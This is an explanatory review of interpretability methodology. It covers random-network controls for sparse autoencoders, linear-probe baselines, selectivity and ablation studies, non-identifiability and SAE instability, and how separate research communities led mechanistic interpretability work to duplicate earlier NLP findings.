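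They trained SAEs on five versions of these models. The first was the trained model, and the second was the model before training. The third and fourth replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, except that the fourth kept the trained word vectors. The fifth was a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector. Nothing in its activations consistently identifies a word, so no description of a direction should predict anything.

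For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 directions. A language model described each direction from examples, then had to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones in new examples. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

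Another measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of a direction's activation that falls on token *i*, the entropy of the direction is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

A direction that is active only on "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower, and the directions didn't become more complex with depth. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the noise control also had high entropy.

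Bricken's group had already reported much the same pattern of easy single-token directions. Only one of that study's two automated scores favoured the trained model, although Heap and colleagues write that its automated scores "discriminated effectively" between random and trained models. For that score, Claude judged which tokens a direction would make more likely, and its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. The other score, based on activations like the one Heap's group used, favoured the shuffled model, so the overlooked warning in this case came from within MI.

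Heap's paper has also circulated under a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title is about a flaw in the metrics, which fits the evidence better. The researchers acknowledge that a random network may still do something simple, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE could be describing this correctly.

### SAEs with random parts

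Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomise the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a test on artificial data with a known right answer.

They showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while finding almost none of the true directions. They built activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 directions to learn. A direction counted as found if the SAE had one with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance, but one of these, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in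 real models, the designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

For the second test, the researchers used Google's Gemma 2 2B. An SAE's encoder determines which directions are active on an input, and its decoder contains the directions. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. They also tried a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

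| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The score for causal editing combines how well an edit changes the intended attribute with how well it leaves other attributes unchanged. For example, if researchers transfer some of the SAE's codes from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

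The soft-frozen SAE did about as well as the fully trained one, and it accounts for the paper's headline figures on reconstruction and editing. But it is less random than it sounds. If a direction *d* has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point *r*, then

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*,

where *u* is a direction at right angles to *r*. Training is free to choose *u*, so *d* can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a useful feature. Gemma's layer has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can therefore align with a feature almost thirty times better than a random one would. Its good scores show that these measures tolerate a badly aimed dictionary, which is worrying enough, but they don't show that random directions would do. The fully frozen decoder is the better test of that, and it did clearly worse on both measures.

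Two other measures depend only on when each direction is active, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder is a weak control for them, because the encoder can still learn. The first measure is how accurately texts can be classified using the single most informative direction. In one comparison, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, and the SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. The second measure is automated interpretability. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 on it, but only about 30% of the directions in the frozen-encoder version scored above 0.7. A random encoder therefore lowers this score much more than a soft-frozen decoder does (0.88).

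The 0.65 is a problem for the classification measure. With 73,728 directions to choose from, some will correlate with almost any category of text, and the measure picks the best. Bennett's group had shown that searching thousands of voxels in the same way can produce false positives. Here the correlation need not be a fluke, because even a random combination of Gemma's activations carries information about the text, but it isn't evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

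Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a case against SAEs themselves.

### Linear probes and plain prompts

Even if an SAE beats every random baseline, a simpler method may do the same job better. In early 2025, three groups reported that simpler methods often did.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE directions with ordinary probes. They chose conditions in which they thought SAEs might help, such as very few labelled examples or some incorrect labels. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested how well methods detect concepts in Gemma models and steer the models towards them. Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer,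 and the difference between two average activations did very well at detection, while SAEs were not competitive at either. At Google DeepMind, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and others found that linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAE-based probes, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

These baselines were already well known. NLP researchers had been fitting linear probes since 2016, and the difference between two averages is about the simplest direction to calculate. The SAE papers of 2023 had mostly compared their directions with neurons, random directions and PCA. The case for SAEs began with the claim that neurons are poor units of analysis, so neurons were a weak baseline.

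The early papers have a partial defence. Bricken's group proposed SAEs as a way to break activations into understandable parts, not as a better classifier for harmful requests. They also listed linear probing as a related field, though they left the discussion to an earlier paper. The comparison became urgent only once people hoped SAEs would help with practical tasks. MI researchers made the comparison themselves, and Nanda helped write two of these three studies.

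### Where SAEs still do well

People who still use SAEs mainly reply that there is no probe to compare with when nobody knows what to look for. The Google DeepMind team also acknowledged that SAEs might still be useful for exploration.

SAEs also look much better than chance when researchers can check them against a known answer. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a network that reads the moves of chess games. Coverage measures how well single directions classify properties of the board, such as which piece is on a given square. Reconstruction measures how much of the board researchers can recover from the most precise directions. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on reconstruction, compared with 0.11 and 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random network of the same design.

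Linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures, so the SAEs recovered less than was possible with labelled data. The study also shows that the reconstruction score can mislead. In the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the SAEs still scored 0.52 on reconstruction. That score came from pieces still on their starting squares, and it fell to 0.01 when the researchers masked those squares.

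Random networks score misleadingly well on the measures for language but not on those for chess. Heap's group suggest that this is because words are both rare and meaningful, so a network that merely passes them on will seem to have sensible features. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

SAE training doesn't use a direction's effect on the output, so that effect gives further evidence. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the text on which Anthropic trained its one-layer model, but 81% of the tokens on which one SAE direction is active. Removing the direction made the model worse at predicting Arabic. Fixing the activation of directions like this one at a high value made the model write text that matched their interpretation.

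Circuits can also be smaller when they are made of SAE directions instead of neurons. Shi's survey reports that Samuel Marks and colleagues used about 100 directions to explain most of Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs to their subjects. Explaining half of that ability took about 1,500 neurons. However, the circuits that the team interpreted were even smaller and had a faithfulness of only 21%. Removing the part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct also severely disrupted the model.

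### How long each control took

The table starts the clock in autumn 2023, when the two main SAE papers appeared.

| Earlier warning | Later use of SAEs | Did the 2023 papers run the control? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps can survive random weights (2018) | Describing what a network has learned | Yes. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of a one-layer model | None, but 15 months until Heap and colleagues tested larger models |
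| Random directions in BERT have coherent top examples (2021) | Naming directions from examples | Yes. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations, and Cunningham and colleagues tested random directions | None |
| Random networks and arbitrary labels can give probes high scores (2018, 2019) | Scoring a whole dictionary | In part. They tested random directions and a random network, but not an SAE with random parts | About 28 months, until Korznikov and colleagues |
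| Linear probes are a standard way to detect a concept (from 2016) | Detecting known concepts | No. They mainly used neurons, PCA and random directions | Under 18 months, and less for chess |

The charge that mechanistic researchers missed earlier warnings fails for random weights and top examples. It is weak for SAEs with random parts, because nobody could have copied that control from the literature on probes without first working out what it would mean for an SAE. The critics' best case is the late comparison with linear probes. This ordinary baseline was a real omission from the 2023 papers, though no earlier paper had specifically warned about it.

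### Does the lesson of the salmon extend to every method?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025, describes a dead salmon as a case in which researchers run a complete analysis on a system they know contains no relevant mechanism, and still get an explanation. It cites examples for saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuits and causal abstraction.

The paper's own demonstration uses a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. In some layers, the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 0.05 threshold without correction for multiple tests. A probe also predicted the sentiment with some accuracy.

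The correlations are like those in the salmon, and the paper predicts that they will disappear after correcting for multiple tests. The probe's result is different because a random BERT still passes on information about its words, and "awful" suggests a bad review whatever the network's weights are. A probe that reads sentiment from this network detects real information, but it would be a mistake to claim that the network had worked out the sentiment. The same is true of an SAE direction that responds to "span" in a random transformer. The salmon is a poor model for these two cases because it had no information about the photographs, and correcting for multiple tests won't fix them.

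The position paper partly allows for this. It separates estimation errors, such as uncorrected tests, from cases in which researchers measure something other than what they claim, and describes the BERT demonstration as combining the two. It also acknowledges that work on probes from 2018 and 2019 had already used random networks as a comparison.

Its practical proposal is to make this comparison a formal test. Researchers would apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* random ones. If *k* of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

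*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Applying the test to probes removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

The paper suggests several comparisons that take less compute, including shuffled labels, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Researchers would need to choose among them carefully. For example, if they rotate every activation vector by the same rotation *R* and then refit a linear probe, the probe performs just as well as before, because *w* · *h* = (*Rw*) · (*Rh*). Such a rotation can test claims about individual units, but not claims about what a probe can read from the whole layer.

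The paper argues that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as limits on a probe's flexibility and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is its reply to the objection that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The history of SAEs supports the reply. MI researchers ran a random-network control in 2023 and another in 2024, but the control did not become routine, and Heap's group still had to argue for it in 2025.

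The paper also calls the comparison with random networks a low bar, because passing it shows only that training made a difference. Several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This includes finding properties that nobody thought to label, the use for which SAEs have the strongest case. The exemption ends when a researcher claims that the model has learned the property, and comparing the model with a random network then takes little effort.

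## Did mechanistic researchers miss earlier warnings about selectivity and non-unique explanations?

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show that training produced a particular unit or direction, but not that the network uses the unit or that the direction belongs to the only reasonable description of the activations. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning had raised both problems before SAEs became popular in 2023.

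### Strongly tuned units that hardly matter

For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists studied the brain by finding which stimuli made a single neuron fire most. By 2018 several groups had shown, for example with Rigotti's recordings from monkeys, that a population of neurons could carry information even if its neurons weren't sharply tuned to particular stimuli. But these results showed what an experimenter could decode, not whether the animal relied on its tuned neurons.

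Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from image classifiers to test directly whether the networks relied on them. Ari Morcos had co-written a study of population activity in cortex two years earlier, and his team adapted neuroscientists' tuning index, which divides the difference between two responses by their sum. Their version, class selectivity, compares a unit's average activation for the class it responds to most with its average for all the others. A unit scores 1 if it responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them.

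The team set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new pictures. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar for a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet and for a second measure, mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

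The two-unit stripes example shows how an untuned unit can matter. Unit 2 had the same average for striped and plain photographs, so its selectivity was zero, but the probe relied on it to cancel the picture's brightness. Setting unit 2 to zero raises the plain wall's score from 0 to 1.5, and the probe classifies it as striped.

Ablation is limited here because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training by adding a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded the units' average selectivity. In one network, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 didn't affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In another, lowering selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy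 in every network they tested.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had merely rotated the selective directions away from the units' axes, and found that selectivity had fallen along other directions too. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units matter for learning during the first epochs (passes through the training data).

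### Units whose removal does matter

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues found units that were both easy to interpret and important. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" and "airport terminal". For each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, they marked where in a picture the unit was most active. They then compared that area with the areas a separate program had labelled as snow, trees and so on, and scored each match by dividing the area of overlap by the total area that either one covered.

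They then removed units and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy was 81.4% with all units in place. Removing the four most important units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced it to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. When they kept only the top 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%.

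Bau's group did a similar experiment on a network that generates pictures. Removing 20 "tree" units erased more than half of the tree pixels from its outdoor scenes, and the network drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. This result is hard to explain if the units only correlate with trees.

The two teams measured different things, which may explain why these results look inconsistent with those of Morcos's group. A snow detector responds to ski resorts, glaciers and snowy forests, so it may have low selectivity for any one class while being highly selective for snow. Morcos and colleagues point out that they didn't measure selectivity for such features. They also averaged the drop in accuracy over all classes. Removing Bau's top 20 units for ski resorts lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the effect on ski resorts would barely show in an average.

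Bau's group also chose the units by how much damage their removal caused, then looked at what those units detected. So the experiment doesn't establish that a well-labelled unit picked at random would matter. Units that were important to many classes did match concepts better, which is some evidence that a unit's importance is linked to how well it matches a concept.

The labels often fit their units only loosely. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises an earlier version of the method because even its best examples had an overlap score of only 30%, and most units scored below 4%. But a low score can understate how informative a unit is. Bau's aeroplane unit scored 9%, yet a simple threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy on a different set of photographs. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations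 via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues had also found that units were easier to interpret than the directions of a randomly chosen, equally powerful basis.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even when removing a part has a large effect, it can be hard to say what the part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

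Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated a microprocessor running three video games and disabled each transistor in turn. Many of these lesions stopped all three games and many had no effect, but some stopped only one. By the usual logic of lesion studies, transistors whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong would be "Donkey Kong transistors". But those transistors carry out elementary operations, such as steps in addition, and are not specific to any game.

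Jonas and Kording also treated each transistor's switching as if it were a neuron's firing, and compared it with the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently displayed. Some transistors had clear tuning curves for brightness, but these curves revealed little about the transistors' roles, because a transistor's switching is only very indirectly connected to a pixel on the screen.

The analogy with brains is open to objections, some of which Jonas and Kording raise themselves. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel, and they evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the chip. The 6502 also differs from an artificial network. It is a general-purpose chip that reads its games from memory, so we wouldn't expect any part of it to specialise in one game. A trained network stores what it has learned in its own weights, and its units can specialise,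 as the snow detectors did. The study shows that lesions and tuning curves can mislead even in a fully known system, but not how often they mislead in a neural network.

The experiments on selectivity and on the microprocessor all appeared before the SAE papers of 2023. Their warning applies to SAEs because a direction that responds mainly to Arabic text is a new kind of strongly tuned unit. The necessary control is an intervention that tests a specific prediction. Bricken's group ran one on the Arabic direction, and Cunningham's group ran one on the directions for a name. By the definition used here, MI researchers did not miss the warning about selectivity.

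Mechanistic researchers did remain exposed to the selectivity problem in one respect. A high automated interpretability score for a direction, much like sharp tuning in a neuron, is not evidence that the model uses that direction. Hu and colleagues conclude more broadly from the conflict between Morcos's and Bau's results that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis, whether it is a neuron, an SAE direction or a whole population.

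### Why unlabelled pictures can't identify their own factors

The other warning comes from research on disentanglement, which tries to learn a separate number for each factor behind a set of pictures. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved that this is impossible from unlabelled data alone.

Suppose a program draws faces from two numbers, *z*<sub>1</sub> for the lighting and *z*<sub>2</sub> for the angle of the head. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. As with the normally distributed concepts behind a layer's activations, rotating them doesn't change their distribution. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

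*u*<sub>1</sub> = 0.71*z*<sub>1</sub> + 0.71*z*<sub>2</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> = −0.71*z*<sub>1</sub> + 0.71*z*<sub>2</sub>.

A second program could take *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, rotate them back, and draw the face as before. The two programs would produce the same faces equally often, so nobody could tell from the faces which program had drawn them. But in the second program, changing *u*<sub>1</sub> alters both the lighting and the angle, so its numbers are entangled.

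The proof extends this to independent factors with any continuous distribution. It stretches and squeezes each factor until it has a normal distribution, rotates the factors, and then undoes the first step. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on all of the old ones. There are infinitely many such rotations.

This leaves open whether existing methods happen to make good choices in practice. Locatello's group trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six well-known methods. The random seed and each method's settings mattered more than the choice of method, so a lucky run of a poor method could beat an unlucky run of a good one. The group also found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels. Models that disentangled the factors better did not seem to need fewer examples to learn later tasks, although this expected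 benefit had been one of the main reasons for wanting disentanglement.

### How far the proof applies to sparse autoencoders

The theorem doesn't prove that SAEs must fail. It allows the program that draws the faces to be as complicated as necessary, whereas SAEs rely on the assumption that activations are weighted sums of fixed directions. That assumption rules out the stretching step but not a plain rotation.

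Sparsity can then rule out the rotation. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently. An average of 0.02 features are active per input. After a rotation by 45 degrees, an input with either feature has non-zero values for both of the new ones, so the average nearly doubles to 0.04. A method that looks for the sparsest description will select the original features over the rotated ones. This doesn't work for normally distributed features, because they are practically never exactly zero.

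| Hidden factors | How they produce the data | Do unlabelled data determine them? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with any continuous distribution | Any function, however complicated | No |
| Independent and normal | Weighted sum | Only up to a rotation |
| Sparse | Weighted sum | Under further conditions |

The further conditions are demanding, and when they fail, the sparsest description can be wrong. For example, a network might represent "red" and "triangle" as perpendicular directions of length one, both active at strength 1 on every picture of a red triangle. An SAE that penalises the sum of its code values incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 for such a picture if it uses these two directions. A single direction of length one, halfway between them, reproduces the same activations with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. If red triangles are common enough, the penalty favours this merged "red triangle"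 direction, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

Theoretical results on SAEs are similarly mixed. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse, and another in which a modified SAE is guaranteed to recover them if the activations follow a particular model. Nobody can check such assumptions directly in a language model, because its true features are unknown. So, given Locatello's result, SAE researchers need to state and defend the assumptions that make an answer unique.

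### Different dictionaries from the same activations

In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues, including Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda, argued that SAEs do not find "canonical" units. A canonical set would be complete, and its members would not break down further. To test for completeness, the team added directions from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some of the added directions improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others duplicated what it already had and could replace its directions.

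They trained a second SAE on the directions of the first to test whether those directions break down further. Many were combinations. One direction for Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. A larger dictionary may therefore contain more specific combinations, and the right size may depend on what the researcher uses it for.

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In another 2025 study, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from the language model Llama-3-8B, changing only the random starting point. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Part of the instability comes from a few extremely large activations. These dominate one direction in the layer, and separately trained SAEs reconstruct them with different features. Squires and Ravikumar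 point out that the instability also affects model editing, because the same change to a concept will alter the activations differently depending on which SAE defined the concept.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each SAE direction reappears across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 directions, on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted a direction as reappearing in another SAE if its cosine similarity to some direction in that SAE was at least 0.7. About 52% of directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

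The stable directions contributed most to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable directions were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate, but this still damaged both much less than removing the stable ones. The unstable directions tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

However, the unstable directions occupied much the same part of activation space in different runs, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run. The directions they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was far more consistent across runs. A few directions pointing different ways are enough to reach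 every point in a plane, so an SAE can use many different sets of directions to represent it.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than this example suggests. The effective dimension of the unstable directions was about 60% of the layer's full dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Two runs that share a subspace this large agree on much less than two runs that find the same plane in a 32-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

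Reproducibility also has limits as a test. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, but few researchers think those directions are the model's features. In Gerasimov's comparison, SAEs with the older penalty on total activation had almost no unstable directions, but they explained less variance than SAEs that keep a fixed number of directions active. Stability is still useful alongside automated descriptions, because when the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable directions collapsed while the descriptions could still score well.

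Bricken's group had already run a version of this control in 2023. They compared SAEs trained on two language models that differed in their random seeds and found that the features were mostly similar, much more so than the models' neurons. They also reported that features split into more specific ones as the dictionary grew. So they did not miss the warning about uniqueness, although their comparison was less strict than later ones. A direct test of how much the SAE's own random seed matters only appeared about 15 months later.

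### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Circuits can be ambiguous too, even when researchers know exactly what a network computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough to test every possible circuit inside it.

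MI researchers usually search for an explanation in one of two ways, and the team tried both. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had more than 500 interpretations consistent with its activations.

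The other way starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether "*A* and not *B*" or "*B* and not *A*" is true, and another checks whether "*A* or *B*" is true but "*A* and *B*" is not. The team tested two algorithms with interchange interventions, the activation swaps that Geiger's group introduced. Both passed perfectly, and the team found 159 ways in total to match their steps to parts of the network.

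These counts overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. The full network may also hardly rely on a circuit that can compute XOR on its own. But both algorithms passed the swapping test, and that result is harder to dismiss because the test is among the strictest in MI and the algorithms compute different intermediate steps.

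The problem got worse in larger networks. When the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Language models, which have to do many tasks, may therefore be less ambiguous than toy networks, but nobody has shown this. Even when the team considered only the smallest circuits, more than one remained.

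Earlier work on disentanglement contained no specific warning about circuits, so MI researchers did not miss one. Statisticians had long asked whether data determine a model's parameters, and Méloux's group took the question from them.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts and controls the network's behaviour. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour can use any circuit that lets them do so. An auditor who wants to know how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs has a harder task, because two explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input may differ on new ones.

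## Did separate vocabularies cause the duplication?

MI researchers repeated some published work, in several cases under a new name and without citing it. Either they missed the earlier work because it had a different name, or two groups that rarely read each other's papers each made up their own names. In the second case, the separate vocabularies are a symptom of the separation, and agreeing on terms would do little to prevent more duplication.

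### The claim that new words isolated people

Casper argued for the first explanation in 2023. He pointed out that "entanglement" was the more standard term in deep learning when Olah's group began writing about polysemantic neurons and superposition. He suggested that the newer terms may have caused "generational isolation" between groups of AI researchers.

The strongest version of this claim is about the students of the people who coin a term. The coiners may know the older term, but their students learn only the new one. When the students search for earlier work, they find papers that use the new term, cite them, and pass the habit on. Researchers who trained with the older term search for that one, so they miss the newer work. After a few years there are two literatures on one problem, even if everyone has read conscientiously.

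*Zoom In* mentions disentanglement, but that doesn't refute this version. Casper thought its authors knew that literature, and he worried about what their readers would know. In a reply posted as scasper, he wrote that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him.

Casper didn't think vocabulary was the only cause. He described interpretability researchers in AI safety as a small community connected by personal relationships and one online forum, and said he had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. In a 2022 survey he co-wrote, only four of the 21 subsections on methods drew heavily on that community's work, so someone who read only that work would have missed most of the field even if everyone had used the same terms.

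### The claim that separate communities came first

Saphra and Wiegreffe say the separation between researchers came before the difference in vocabulary. According to them, the vision researchers who turned to language in 2021 didn't engage with the people already doing similar work there.

The two groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023, MI researchers shared most of their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. NLP researchers had held the BlackboxNLP workshop since 2018, and their main conferences had offered an interpretability track since 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that MI researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the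 forums as a lack of interest, when many NLP researchers didn't know the MI community existed.

Many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They had joined because of the argument that language models pose an existential risk, which a deeper understanding might reduce. Since 2021, the training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars has been one of their main routes into the field. Because the popular guides started so late, these newcomers could easily miss the work on probing from 2016 to 2020, even though they would have understood its terms.

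Reviews that cover only recent work are still common. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) covers work from 2018 onwards, with an emphasis on 2025 and 2026. It excludes black-box methods and older work that isn't relevant to MI's foundations or recent methods. The NLP controls of 2018 and 2019 fall within that period, but a brain-imaging study from 2003 would be included only if the reviewers regarded it as foundational.

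Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for MI research. This probably helped the newer community grow without relying on the NLP conferences.

NLP researchers' adoption of the label "mechanistic" is a small test of whether words were the main barrier between the groups. If they were, sharing a word should have brought the groups closer together. Saphra and Wiegreffe think it mostly hid the division, which still leads to duplicated research. They add that researchers usually settle disagreements about terms by talking in shared venues, so groups without such venues will tend to keep their own terms. But "mechanistic" names a field, and nobody would find a missing baseline by searching for it, so sharing the names of methods might have helped more.

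The two explanations are also hard to separate in practice, because researchers who change venue may have to change their language too. Nanda studied grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. He reported that it took a lot of effort to adapt this work to "academic interests and language" before submitting it for peer review.

### What the critics complained about

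Saphra and Wiegreffe collected complaints that six researchers made on social media in 2023 and 2024. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi doubted that a reported ability of language models was new, since it reminded him of an example in a 2014 paper by Levy and Goldberg. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in one post, apart from the part about an autoencoder, had already appeared elsewhere, and that the post's failure to acknowledge this was "not atypical". Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch MI researchers rediscover manifolds with complicated shapes.

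Belinkov's complaint about representation engineering was the most specific, and Michael Saxon's was the most general. Saxon complained that many people who study language models don't engage with the literature of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences.

None of the six blamed terminology. Saxon suggested that NLP's preprint rules were a cause, because they put the field's early-career researchers at a disadvantage in publicising their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the ACL's policy discouraged MI researchers from submitting to its conferences, and report that the policy had changed by 2024.

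In these posts, specialists repeatedly recognised their own field's ideas in MI work. The posts can't show how common this was, because people rarely post about a paper that cites everything it should. Specialists may also see more similarity to their own work than there is.

Another post suggests that citations alone wouldn't have satisfied the critics. In 2023 an anonymous account complained that Anthropic was failing to ground its research in existing topics such as compressed sensing, although Elhage and colleagues had discussed it at length the year before. The account also recommended working with academics who had spent years on these topics.

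Kowalska and Kwaśnicka view the conflict more favourably. They think it eventually started a productive dialogue and encouraged both communities to re-evaluate and combine their methods.

### Two questions about each case

If separate vocabularies caused the omissions, we would expect researchers to have cited earlier work more often when it used the same terms. The table sorts the best-documented cases by whether the earlier and later work shared a key term and whether the later work cited the earlier.

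| Later work | Earlier work | Same word? | Cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE papers (2023) | Dictionary learning | Yes | Yes |
| Contrast-consistent search (2022) | Probing | Yes | No |
| *Zoom In* (2020) | Arora's superposition of word meanings | Yes | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | A sparse autoencoder for word vectors (2018) | Yes | No |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) | Disentanglement | No | Yes |
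| Causal tracing (2022) | Causal mediation analysis | No | Yes |
| *Zoom In* (2020) | Disentanglement | No | Mentioned, but no reference |
| Causal scrubbing (2022) | Interchange interventions | No | Not in the original post |
| Representation engineering (2023) | Linear probes | No | Only in a revised version |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | Concept extraction in XAI | No | No |

Researchers properly cited the earlier work in one of the four cases with a shared word and in two of the six without one. There are far too few cases to compare the rates, but they show that a difference in vocabulary is neither necessary nor sufficient for an omission.

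Probing is the clearest case against the claim that separate vocabularies caused the duplication. Burns and colleagues had the right search term and still cited no work on probing. Similarly, the 2018 paper on word vectors and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues both have "sparse" and "interpretable" in their titles.

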